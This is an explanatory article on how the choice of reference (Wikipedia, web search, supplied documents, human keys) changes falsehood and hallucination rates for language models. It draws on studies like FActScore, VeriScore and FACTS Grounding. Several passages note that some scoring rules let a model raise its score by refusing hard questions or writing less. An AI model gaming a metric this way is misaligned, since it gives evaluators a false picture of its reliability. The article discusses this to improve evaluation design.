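# Choosing the reference standard of truth for scoring language model claims

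## What it means to check a model's claim against a reference

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements. Researchers, companies and auditors try to measure how often this happens. They break a model's answers into claims (single statements that someone can check), compare each claim with an outside body of evidence, and report the share that fails as a falsehood rate. The reference standard, or reference, is that body of evidence together with the rules for reading it. The evidence might be Wikipedia, a set of web search results, a specialist's judgment or a file that came with the question.

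In an invented example, someone asks a model about Maren Holt, a councillor in a small coastal town. The model replies that she has sat on the council since 2015, used to be a nurse, chairs the planning committee, and voted against closing the town library. Three evaluators score this answer.

The first evaluator has a three-sentence encyclopedia article. It confirms the 2015 start but lists Holt as chair of the housing committee, a post she left two years ago, and doesn't mention nursing or the library. The second evaluator searches the web and finds the council's own site, a newspaper profile, and a report on the library vote that states that Holt voted for the closure. The third has only a press release from Holt's party, which the user pasted in with the question and which supports all four claims.

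| Claim | Encyclopedia article | Web search | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the council since 2015 | supported | supported | supported |
| Former nurse | nothing either way | supported | supported |
| Chairs the planning committee | contradicted | supported | supported |
| Voted against closing the library | nothing either way | contradicted | supported |
| Falsehood rate, if every claim without support counts as false | 75% | 25% | 0% |

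The answer is the same in every column of the table. Real evaluations show similar gaps. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used the same checking model to check the claims in a small open model's biographies against two sources. Web search results supported 35.1% of the claims in the average biography, while the subject's Wikipedia article supported 14.0%. If unsupported claims count as false, as in the table, the falsehood rate is about 65% with web search and about 86% with Wikipedia. Changing the evidence affected the scores more than changing between the five training methods that the study set out to compare.

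### Agreement with a reference

The council minutes would be a better reference for Holt's library vote, but they are still a document, and the clerk who typed them may have made a mistake. No evaluator can compare a claim with the world directly, so every score measures how closely a model's claims agree with something that people have written down or judged.

Checking claims against a reference limits what the score can mean, though the claims themselves are true or false regardless of the reference. The more careful papers build this limit into their definitions. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-copied scoring method, defines factual precision relative to a knowledge source that the end users trust, rather than as a single global truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses a predicate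 "true" in its formulas and immediately specifies that it means correct under the paper's annotation rules, with no external oracle behind it.

Medicine has settled terms for the same problem. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines the accuracy of a new test as the extent of its agreement with a reference standard, which is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Which method counts as best depends on opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators. When no method qualifies, the FDA wants manufacturers to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity" (the shares of sick and of healthy patients whom a test classifies correctly). The arithmetic is the same, but the names differ because two tests can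 agree and both be wrong.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the usual calculation is also unfair to the new test, because it treats the reference as 100% accurate and counts every disagreement as the new test's error. Holt's model was marked wrong in this way when the encyclopedia article was two years out of date. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion reference standard bias. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) catalogues methods for dealing with it, including several that correct the result when the reference's error rates are known.

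### From an answer to a rate

Most scoring methods for long answers follow the same four steps.

1. Split the answer into claims. FActScore cuts it into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each; ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 averaged about 35 of them. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extract only statements that someone could verify, and leave out advice, opinion and fiction.
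2. Find evidence for each claim. **The reference enters here**, when the evaluator decides where evidence may come from. FActScore looks in Wikipedia. VeriScore sends the claim to Google as a query and keeps up to ten results.
3. Give the claim a label. The person or model that compares the claim with the evidence is the verifier, and the reference's reading rules bind it: whether a partial match is enough, for instance, or what to do when two pages disagree.
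4. Count the labels and compute the rate.

The evidence that reaches the verifier can be quite different from the reference it is nominally checking against. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had one model check 293 claims, first against small collections assembled from the known relevant evidence, then against the full collections, which contained some twenty million passages for the Wikipedia claims. With a single search per claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, although the model and its instructions stayed the same.

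A verifier can fail even when it has the right passage. One claim in that study was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search returned the sentence that refutes it, and the model reached the correct conclusion in its written reasoning but entered "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic consistency check then changed the verdict to "not enough information". Anyone who read only the final score would probably have concluded that the search had failed.

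### Four labels and a formula

A claim is *supported* when the reference contains enough evidence for it, and *contradicted* (many papers write "refuted") when the reference contains evidence that it is false. It is *unresolved* when the reference contains neither, as with Holt's nursing career in the encyclopedia article. Some papers merge contradicted and unresolved claims into one label, *unsupported*.

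Valjakka and colleagues write R ⊨ c when reference R provides sufficient evidence for claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts c. Lack of support, written R ⊭ c, is strictly weaker than contradiction, because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it.

The verifier needs a further rule for claims with several parts, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California," which has three. Song and colleagues count such a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part, and as contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part.

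Labels also depend on a date. The answer to whether Holt chairs the planning committee is different now from three years ago, so the evaluator has to fix a reference date and judge whether each claim was true on that date. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) attach a reference date to every label in their Japanese benchmark. The date matters for the 46% of questions whose answers can change over time.

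Now the rate. Write S, C and U for the numbers of supported, contradicted and unresolved claims:

falsehood rate = (C + a·U) / (S + C + b·U)

Here a and b are each 0 or 1. Setting a to 1 counts unresolved claims as false, and setting b to 1 keeps them in the total. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 makes no sense, because it would count a claim as false while leaving it out of the total. The other three combinations make sense, and evaluators use all of them.

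How much this matters depends on U, which is often large. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from model answers against Google results. They found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 unresolved. Because there were so few contradictions, the team merged the last two groups into "unsupported" for the rest of the paper. That was a reasonable decision for comparing models with each other, but look at what the choice does to the rate:

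| Unresolved claims | Formula | Holt, encyclopedia article | The 320 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| count as false | (C + U) / (S + C + U) | 75% | 45% |
| count, but not as false | C / (S + C + U) | 25% | 2.8% |
| drop out | C / (S + C) | 50% | 4.9% |

So the same labels can produce a headline of "45% false" or "3% false". The numerator changes between the first and second rows, and the denominator changes between the second and third.

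Coverage, the share of claims that the reference can settle either way, is (S + C) / (S + C + U). The middle row's rate equals the bottom row's rate times coverage. A poor reference therefore makes a model look better under the middle convention, because claims that the reference can't settle enlarge the denominator. Under the top convention, those claims count against the model.

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind their score: that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim has equal weight, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They score each answer separately and average the results, leaving out answers in which the model declined to respond. A model can therefore improve its score by refusing hard questions, and it can also do so by writing less.

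A certified rate is a falsehood rate, or an upper limit on one, that an auditor vouches for, and it depends on all of these choices. If an auditor signs "at most 5% false" without naming the reference, the reference date and the treatment of unresolved claims, nobody can check that figure. Amatya and colleagues also warn against certifying a system's factual reliability on automatic scores alone.

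### What evaluators use as a reference

References in current use fall into four families.

A fixed corpus is a body of text that does not change during the evaluation, most often a dated copy of Wikipedia. FActScore uses a fixed corpus.

Methods that use web search, such as VeriScore and SAFE, check each claim against whatever a search engine returns. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE has a model split a long answer into facts, search for each one and judge it from the results.

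The reference can be human judgment instead of retrieved text. An expert can judge the claim, or people can write an answer key of questions and accepted answers in advance. The verifier then compares the model's answer with the key.

Supplied documents are the files the model received with the question, like Holt's press release. Scoring a claim against them measures faithfulness (whether the documents support the claim), not factuality (whether the claim is true). The verifier's instructions in *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question-answering systems inside companies, likewise define the faithfulness score as a measure of grounding in the retrieved evidence, not of factual correctness.

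### What a reference has to offer

A reference needs to be accurate, but even respectable references can contain errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia and found that one matched an incorrect sentence in Wikipedia. A Wikipedia table had the correct figure.

At least for obscure subjects, it is harder to find a reference that covers the model's claims than one that is accurate. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had a model write roughly a million encyclopedia articles on subjects it chose. Wikipedia covers only 56.7% of those subjects. Where a Wikipedia article existed, 30.5% of the claims were still unresolved, while 1.2% were contradicted.

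A reference should also be independent of the model under test. In medicine, the FDA asks people who construct a new reference standard to do so without looking at the new test's results, ideally before they collect any specimens. With language models, dependence can be hard to notice. If the same chatbot wrote Holt's newspaper profile, the profile provides no evidence for the nursing claim. The search can also introduce dependence, since a query that repeats the model's claim tends to return pages that repeat it as well. Saeed and Razniewski search with the subject's name alone, so that the model's wording cannot influence which evidence they find.

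A check should be repeatable, so that a second evaluator gets the same result. Search results change from week to week, and freezing the reference only partly solves this because the verifier's verdicts can vary too. Pavlíček and colleagues found that an identical request could receive a different verdict on another run. They suspect server caching but didn't isolate the cause.

Cost determines more of the choices about how to check claims than most researchers admit. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to split it into facts and check them against Wikipedia. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim to have three professional annotators verify it from scratch against selected web sources. At their average of 11.3 claims per answer, that comes to roughly $85 per answer.

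Finally, the people affected by the rate have to accept the reference. Holt's party would accept the press release, but her opponents would not. Niwa and colleagues addressed this problem by relying on judgments that other institutions had already made. Before searching, they listed 1,397 web domains, including government and university sites, the sites of national newspaper association members and companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and sites that Wikipedia's editors had repeatedly allowed as sources. Annotators could use evidence only from these domains. Critics can still object to the list, but they would be objecting to named sources rather than to whatever page an annotator happened to find.

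## Deciding between accuracy about the world and fidelity to supplied documents

The press release from Holt's party supports all four claims in the model's answer, but one of the four is false. Repeating it was correct if the user asked for a summary of the press release, but an error if the user wanted to know how Holt voted. An evaluator has to decide which of these users the score is for before choosing a reference, because the reference determines whether a document's mistakes count against the model.

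The first user needs a faithfulness score and the second a factuality score, but researchers use "hallucination" for both unfaithful and false content. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), which presents 827 Arabic test questions, defines a faithfulness hallucination as content that the input doesn't support, even if it is correct. So "20% hallucinated" could mean that a fifth of the answers contained something false, or that a fifth contained something the document didn't support.

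### Two definitions and six answers

Valjakka and colleagues define both targets as verdicts on a whole answer, which is checked against a reference R. As before, R ⊨ c means that R supports the claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts it.

- An answer is unfaithful if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c.
- An answer is nonfactual if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any claim c that is specific and false.

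A specific claim gives a name, date, number, place or similar detail. The study's annotators decided whether each one was false by reading the reference first, then checking Wikipedia and searching the web if the reference wasn't enough to decide. "I am not sure" passes the factuality test because it asserts nothing that could be false.

One bad claim fails a whole answer, so these rates aren't comparable with rates per claim. If 5% of claims fail, independently of each other, about 64% of answers with twenty claims will fail. Alansari and Luqman are more lenient towards an answer that gets the main question right and then adds a fabricated detail. They class it as non-hallucinated and record a "partial hallucination" separately.

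Now suppose that at the council's March meeting, Holt voted to close the library. A user asks how she voted and supplies one of two documents. The first is an extract from the minutes, which records her vote correctly but gives no date. The second is the press release, which incorrectly records that she voted against the closure.

| Supplied document | Model's answer | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
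| Minutes (correct) | "For." | yes | yes |
| Minutes (correct) | "For, at the March meeting." | no | yes |
| Minutes (correct) | "For, at the May meeting." | no | no |
| Minutes (correct) | "Against." | no | no |
| Press release (wrong) | "Against." | yes | no |
| Press release (wrong) | "For." | no | yes |

The four answers based on the minutes are the four cases that Valjakka and colleagues work through. The verdict differs between the two targets only for the answer that mentions March, which is right and adds a true detail that is not in the extract.

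When everything in the document is true, faithfulness is the stricter test. A true document can't support a false claim, so every false answer is also unfaithful, and the share of unfaithful answers is an upper limit on the share of false ones. If an auditor's verifier makes no mistakes and finds that 3% of answers depart from a set of correct documents, at most 3% contain a specific falsehood.

That limit doesn't hold for the press release, because a model can repeat it faithfully and still be wrong. If one document in ten is wrong on the point the user asks about, a model that copies its documents perfectly has an unfaithfulness rate of 0% and a falsehood rate of 10%.

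The table's last row also shows that the formal definition of factuality assumes the reference is correct. The answer "For" is true but contradicts the press release, so R ⊨ ¬c holds and the formula marks the answer as nonfactual. The assumption was reasonable for the short answer keys in the study (though keys contain errors too), but an evaluator who doesn't trust the supplied documents has to measure factuality against something else.

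### Rewarding a model for repeating a false document

Some tests supply misleading documents on purpose. NQ-Swap's makers altered passages so that the answer in the text conflicts with what a model learned in training, and the accuracy score counts the altered answer as correct. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses NQ-Swap to compare methods that steer a model towards the supplied text as it chooses its next word. Accuracy for Mistral-7B, a small open model, ranged from 3% to 74%, depending on the method. A score of 74% is good as a measure of faithfulness to the text, but it would be terrible as a measure of factuality, because most of the altered answers are false.

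There is still a good case for faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a text about the 2024 Paris Olympics and a model that is more likely to answer Tokyo from memory. The document is right and the model's memory is out of date. They argue that in medicine, law and finance a model should follow its input even when its own knowledge offers a plausible alternative. This argument depends on the documents being more reliable than the model's memory, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure.

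Attribution complicates the scoring. "According to the press release, Holt voted against" is both faithful and true, because it only claims what the press release says, but the user may still believe that she voted against. If the model adds "but the minutes record a vote for closure", and the minutes weren't among the supplied documents, the most useful part of the answer fails a strict faithfulness test. An evaluator who wants models to warn users about bad documents needs to exempt such warnings explicitly.

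### One set of answers scored both ways

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the choice of target matters for a fixed set of answers. They drew 300 questions, in roughly equal numbers, from three public question sets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factuality and found hallucinations in about 45% of them. The rate was 30% on TriviaQA, 31% on TruthfulQA and 72% on HotpotQA.

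Seven language models then served as verifiers, each given the short reference answer from the question set and one of three instructions. The faithfulness instruction defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or fails to support, and it forbids outside knowledge. The factuality instruction distinguishes missing details from contradicted ones and allows correct additions. A third instruction, which extends the factuality version with rules for awkward cases such as a reference answer that is itself a refusal, brought no consistent improvement.

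The paper gives each verifier's bias, which is its hallucination rate minus the annotator's. Adding the annotator's rate back gives the headline that a benchmark would have reported. These are the headlines for the 300 Mistral-7B answers, of which the annotator marked 51% as hallucinated:

| Verifier | Faithfulness instruction | Factuality instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 54% |
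| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5-nano | 69% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers under the faithfulness instruction, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had passed. Given the same answers and reference under the factuality instruction, it flagged 176.

Claude Opus 4.7's results barely changed, and the study doesn't establish why. The model may have applied the faithfulness instruction loosely and accepted true additions anyway. If so, it agreed closely with the annotator because it didn't quite follow the instruction, and it would be a poor choice for someone who wanted strict faithfulness.

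Llama-3-8B's 13% is instead too low, because it missed 117 of the 153 answers that the annotator had marked as hallucinated. All seven verifiers had passed a check on six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so passing a check like that is not enough to validate a verifier. An overall rate close to the annotator's isn't enough either. GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 32 answers and missed 24, and its 54% is close to the annotator's 51% only because most of those errors cancelled out.

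The improvement came from the change in definition, and the factuality instruction's extra length and decision tree had little effect. The team tested this by writing a short factuality instruction and a faithfulness instruction with a decision tree, then running all four versions on the 900 answers with GPT-5-mini. The faithfulness instructions produced hallucination rates of 73% (short) and 78% (with the tree), while both factuality instructions produced 44%.

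A separate experiment tested whether additions to correct answers triggered the false alarms. The team took 140 answers that two annotators had both passed and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to the part that answered the question, by deletion only. People who couldn't see the verifier's labels checked the cuts and rejected two. In the remaining 138 pairs, the average length fell from 48 words to 16. Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5-mini flagged 53% of the full answers and 23% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went from passed to flagged. Additions therefore explain more than half of these false alarms, but not all.

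Automatic methods that predate language-model verifiers have the same problem. The study also tried an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. With the reference answer as the starting text and the usual cutoff, it flagged 95% to 96% of each model's answers. This affects many published papers on hallucination detectors, which label their test answers by similarity to a short reference. Valjakka and colleagues treat these as faithfulness labels, whatever the papers call them.

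These results may not carry over to other settings. The references were only a few words long, which left unusually large room for true additions, and a ten-page document would leave less. The models that wrote the answers were small and old. The main results use one annotator's labels, though a second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 90% of them. Nobody recorded how often the annotators needed outside sources. The annotators were also labelling for factuality, so the faithfulness verifiers' "errors" are errors only for an evaluator who also wants to measure factuality.

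Length may be a bigger concern. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers mid-text. Even among complete answers, the three best verifiers under the factuality instruction disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest and 18% to 19% of the longest. The longest were about a paragraph, much shorter than many answers people now get from chatbots.

### From summaries to training data

The distinction comes from research on automatic summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people examine one-sentence summaries that the neural systems of the time wrote for news articles. The researchers called a statement that misrepresents the article an intrinsic hallucination, and a statement that adds something the article doesn't contain an extrinsic one. In the notation above, R ⊨ ¬c is the standard intrinsic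 case. R neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic claim, which may be true.

More than 70% of the 2020 summaries contained a hallucination of some kind, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, those that added material not found in the source, were wrong. An evaluator who treated every unsupported addition as false would have made few mistakes. By contrast, most of the correct answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected from Mistral-7B contained material that a strict verifier couldn't find in the reference. Equating "unsupported" with "false" is a habit from a period when it caused few errors, although the tasks also differ, so this comparison is not a clean measure of progress.

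*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds another reference, the model's training data. It keeps "intrinsic" for output that conflicts with the input, uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data, and treats factuality separately. Suppose a model's training data ended while Holt still chaired the housing committee. If the model now names her as chair, the claim is false, but it isn't a hallucination under this scheme because it matches the training data.

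That is useful to a developer, who would fix a model with outdated data differently from one that makes things up. Outsiders mostly can't inspect the training data, so HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that models have trained on it. It also includes questions about invented things, such as nonexistent animals and medicines, which a model should decline to answer. Agreement with the training data doesn't matter to a user who wants to know whether an answer is right.

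The older and newer meanings of "extrinsic" are both in use, so a report that uses the word should define it. For example, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality", which combines two references that can disagree.

### Tests built on supplied documents

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, is one of the best-known faithfulness tests for long documents. Each task consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Three models from different companies score each response. They first check whether it adequately addresses the request, and disqualify it if it doesn't. They then check whether the document supports everything in the response. The test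 averages the three models' scores because a single model might favour its own company's models.

The first step stops a model from raising its score by refusing or writing very little, which both formal definitions allow.

An evaluator can fairly count a true statement that isn't in the document as a failure when the task tells the model to use only the document. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the models received a question and no document, so the faithfulness verifiers applied a restriction that the models had not been given.

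At its release, the test's best score was 83.6%, from an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its successor, the FACTS Benchmark Suite of December 2025, combines a revised grounding test with tests of answering from memory, with web search, and about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score at launch, 68.8%. Newer models have since replaced both leaders. The overall score averages a faithfulness test with three tests that are mostly about factuality, so the lower figure doesn't show that grounding got worse. Readers who want evidence about faithfulness need the separate grounding score.

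### Which target for which use

A simple question settles most cases: if the document were wrong, would the user want the answer to repeat the error?

A contract summary should be scored on faithfulness, with the contract as the only reference. If the contract gives a notice period of 30 days and both parties remember agreeing on 60, the summary should still give 30, because the reader needs to know what the contract contains. A true remark about how courts treat such clauses counts as a failure unless the user asked for legal background. A summary that leaves out the penalty clause can still be both faithful to the contract and accurate about the world, so the evaluator has to measure completeness separately.

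Answering from a company's files is harder because the company wants the model to stick to them, while an employee who asks about parental leave wants the rule that applies today. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers based on a staff handbook, and a verifier finds that 40 of them (4%) depart from it. If the handbook is out of date on 50 of the other questions and the model repeats the old rule each time, at least 5% of the answers are false, or 9% if the 40 departures are false as well. The company therefore has no grounds for telling staff that 96% of the answers are correct. The sensible approach is to score the model for faithfulness and audit a sample of the files for accuracy, so that the company knows whether to fix the model or the handbook.

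For open questions with no supplied document, the target is factuality. The reference only helps establish what is true, so a claim shouldn't fail just because the reference omits it (how to count such claims is a separate decision). Valjakka and colleagues recommend instructing the verifier to distinguish claims the reference omits from claims it contradicts, and first testing the verifier on a small human-labelled sample. Their seven verifiers behaved so differently that skipping this test would be reckless.

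Research reports with citations need both rates. The reader wants true statements, and also wants to be able to check them by following the links. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, scored "deep research" systems, which search the web over many steps and then write a report. The systems wrote articles on 100 subjects for which Wikipedia had a recent article that had passed its "Good Article" review. A verifier model compared the statements with the pages that each system cited and also with the Wikipedia article. These are some of the results from December 2025:

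| System | Cited page supports the statement | Statement conflicts with the cited page | Statement conflicts with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 67.6% | 3.1% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 67.0% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| Grok Deep Search | 60.6% | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 28.3% | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 2.9% | 24.7% |

The systems rank differently in each column. Grok's citations supported its statements twice as often as Perplexity's did, but Grok conflicted with Wikipedia more often. LangChain with GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of conflict with its own citations and by far the highest with Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have stuck to its sources and picked up errors from them. That is hard to believe, since the pages it cited supported only 7% of its statements (first column). They also note that this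 system cited very little. A statement without a citation has nothing to conflict with, so a low conflict rate means little without the support rate.

The support rate also has problems, because some cited pages are behind paywalls and some systems place their citations inconsistently, so the figure is only supplementary in the paper. The Wikipedia column has a less obvious weakness. The systems were instructed not to read Wikipedia, but 34% of Perplexity's statements, 23% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's cited the same article that served as the reference. These three systems also had the lowest rates of conflict with Wikipedia. The team removed such statements before measuring how much of each Wikipedia article the systems had covered. If the statements stayed in the conflict counts, part of the apparent accuracy comes from copying the reference.

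An evaluator who checks each statement against both its cited page and an independent reference can distinguish different kinds of failure. If the cited page supports a statement and the reference contradicts it, the system probably chose a bad source. If the cited page doesn't support the statement and the reference contradicts it, the system misread its source or made something up. If the statement is true but the cited page doesn't support it, the reader can't verify it from the citation. Separate averages for the two checks don't show how often each of these happens, so the evaluator should publish the counts for each combination.

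## Using a fixed corpus such as Wikipedia as the reference

The simplest reference for measuring factuality is a fixed corpus, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. Two teams with the same copy check claims against the same text, and either team can repeat the check a year later. The check shows only that the copy supports a claim, not that the claim is true, so even someone who doubts the claim can confirm the result.

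Convenience is another reason to use Wikipedia. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) test how a model continues a piece of text, and they limit the ground truth to Wikipedia because it "helps simplify the evaluation setup". They regard finding the relevant facts among everything known about the world as the biggest difficulty in scoring free text. With Wikipedia, they only need to find the right article. One of their measures then counts the names in the model's text that don't appear in that article.

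Using a fixed corpus can limit which questions are asked. LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts, came with a method for checking answers through Google. *IUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how uncertain a model is about its claims, used only 50 of those prompts, picked by hand because they had Wikipedia entries, and checked the answers against Wikipedia to keep the results consistent and reproducible. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) asked language models about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and left out subjects whose Wikipedia pages were stubs or had fewer than 200 characters. That's sensible because a stub can verify few claims, but the resulting scores describe subjects that Wikipedia covers reasonably well. Someone who asks about a village stream should expect less accurate answers.

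### FActScore step by step

Min and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. Their human evaluation went like this:

1. Choose 183 people who have a Wikipedia page, spread over five levels of fame and four regions of the world.
2. Ask the model for a biography of each person.
3. Have InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, split the biography into atomic facts, which human annotators then correct.
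4. Have other annotators label each fact as irrelevant to the question, supported by English Wikipedia, or not supported.
5. Average the share of supported facts over the biographies, leaving out refusals.

"Not supported" covers both contradicted and unresolved facts, so a true statement that Wikipedia omits counts against the model.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they thought two of their assumptions held reasonably well there: that whether the corpus supports a fact is undisputed, and that the corpus doesn't contradict itself. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, but about 70% of the disagreements came from facts whose support was debatable. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia article labels him an inventor, but he commercialised the metal detector, which someone else had invented. Another 5% arose because Wikipedia was inconsistent. It gave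 both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

An automatic version replaces the annotators with a language model. It splits a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023 into passages of up to 256 tokens and, for each fact, retrieves the five most relevant passages from the subject's own article. The model then reads the passages and the fact and answers "True or False?" Without the passages, the model accepts too many facts. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's biographies from memory, it accepted 82% of the facts, compared with 48% when it had the passages and 42.5% for the human annotators.

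In 2023, human evaluators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure.

For PerplexityAI, the published shares are 64.9% supported, 11.1% not supported and 14.8% irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. These shares give the score of 71.5% only if irrelevant facts count as failures. Excluding them would raise the score to roughly 85%. Penalizing a system for pasting in irrelevant search results is defensible, but the remaining 28.5% then includes irrelevant facts as well as those Wikipedia did not support.

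OpenAI has since retired InstructGPT, one of the two verifiers, and newer versions have replaced the Llama model that was the other. Later work still uses the set of 183 people, including *Beyond Precision* (2026), which also measures what biographies leave out. *Embedding Trust* (2025) lists later methods based on the original, including SAFE, VeriScore and the multilingual Multi-FAct.

Braslavski and colleagues give a better idea of how current models score. They sorted their subjects by how often people view the Wikipedia pages. Depending on the topic, the subject's own page supported 74% to 88% of GPT-5's claims about the most viewed subjects and 50% to 63% of its claims about the least viewed. Newer models have come out since GPT-5. Comparing these scores with those from 2023 doesn't measure progress, because the subjects and verifier differ. Scores still drop for obscure subjects, partly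 because their articles contain little information.

Replacing the verifiers turned out to matter a great deal. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, ran four open models on the facts that people had labelled in 2023:

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
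| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

PerplexityAI's score ranges from 53% to 82% with the same answers and the same encyclopedia. Lage and Ostermann also rescored the biographies that ten models had written for the original study. The two original verifiers had given GPT-4 73.1% and 59.9%, and their combination of a new splitter and a new verifier gave it 50.1%. The order of the ten models barely changed, apart from a near tie between GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A fixed corpus therefore makes it fairly safe to rank models, but an absolute rate also depends on how claims are checked against the corpus.

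### How accurate is Wikipedia?

Wikipedia's own rules ask editors to back up anything a reader might challenge with a published source. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci et al., 2025) tested this on 1,485 biographies, including those of all the people in FActScore. The researchers split the articles into claims, then checked almost 50,000 claims from the introductions against the rest of the same article and almost 100,000 claims from the main text against the web pages that their sentences cite. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the claims. In an earlier pilot, it agreed with three of the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other.

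The rest of the article did not support 19.3% of the claims in the introduction, and the cited pages did not support 26.5% of the claims in the main text.

Neither figure is an error rate. The introductions often gave a date or place of birth that appeared nowhere else in the article, and most of those are presumably right. Walden and colleagues left out sources in print or behind a paywall because they couldn't check them at scale. Editors also often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover several sentences, which the method can't account for. But Walden and colleagues examined only sentences that carry a citation, and they suspect that support would be lower across all sentences that should have one.

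An older study indicates roughly how much of such a figure can be due to the checker's mistakes. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, a system that finds doubtful citations and suggests better ones. Crowd workers looked at one passage from each doubtful source. The team then took 136 citations for which the workers had seen no evidence and read the sources properly. They found no evidence in 41.3% of these cases, but in 30.2% the source contained full support, either in a single passage or spread over several. The 41.3% covers only citations that SIDE had flagged and crowd workers had then failed to confirm, although it is sometimes quoted as a figure for Wikipedia as a whole.

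Petroni and colleagues also point out that a claim with a bad citation may still be true. If the page that Holt's article cites for her 2015 election has gone offline, a reader can no longer check the date, but she was still elected that year. A missing citation is a reason to trust a statement less, but showing that the statement is false requires evidence against it.

Contradictions come closer to that, because when two statements in Wikipedia contradict each other, at least one is wrong. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. Their system searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicts with each fact and flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of those. That is 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to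 5.0%), which is a lower bound because the search can miss contradictions.

For example, one Wikipedia article says François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the French duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, while a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. A verifier that stops at the first relevant passage will pass or fail a claim about this date depending on which page it finds. The same problem affects datasets made from Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checkers, Wikipedia also contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. The figure is 4.0% for AmbigQA, a set of questions that should each have only one answer.

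The team separately collected 331 contradictions from important articles. More than half involved numbers, and 23% differed by a single unit, often one year. If a model's contradicted claims are mostly years that are off by one, an evaluator should check the sources before counting those claims as model errors.

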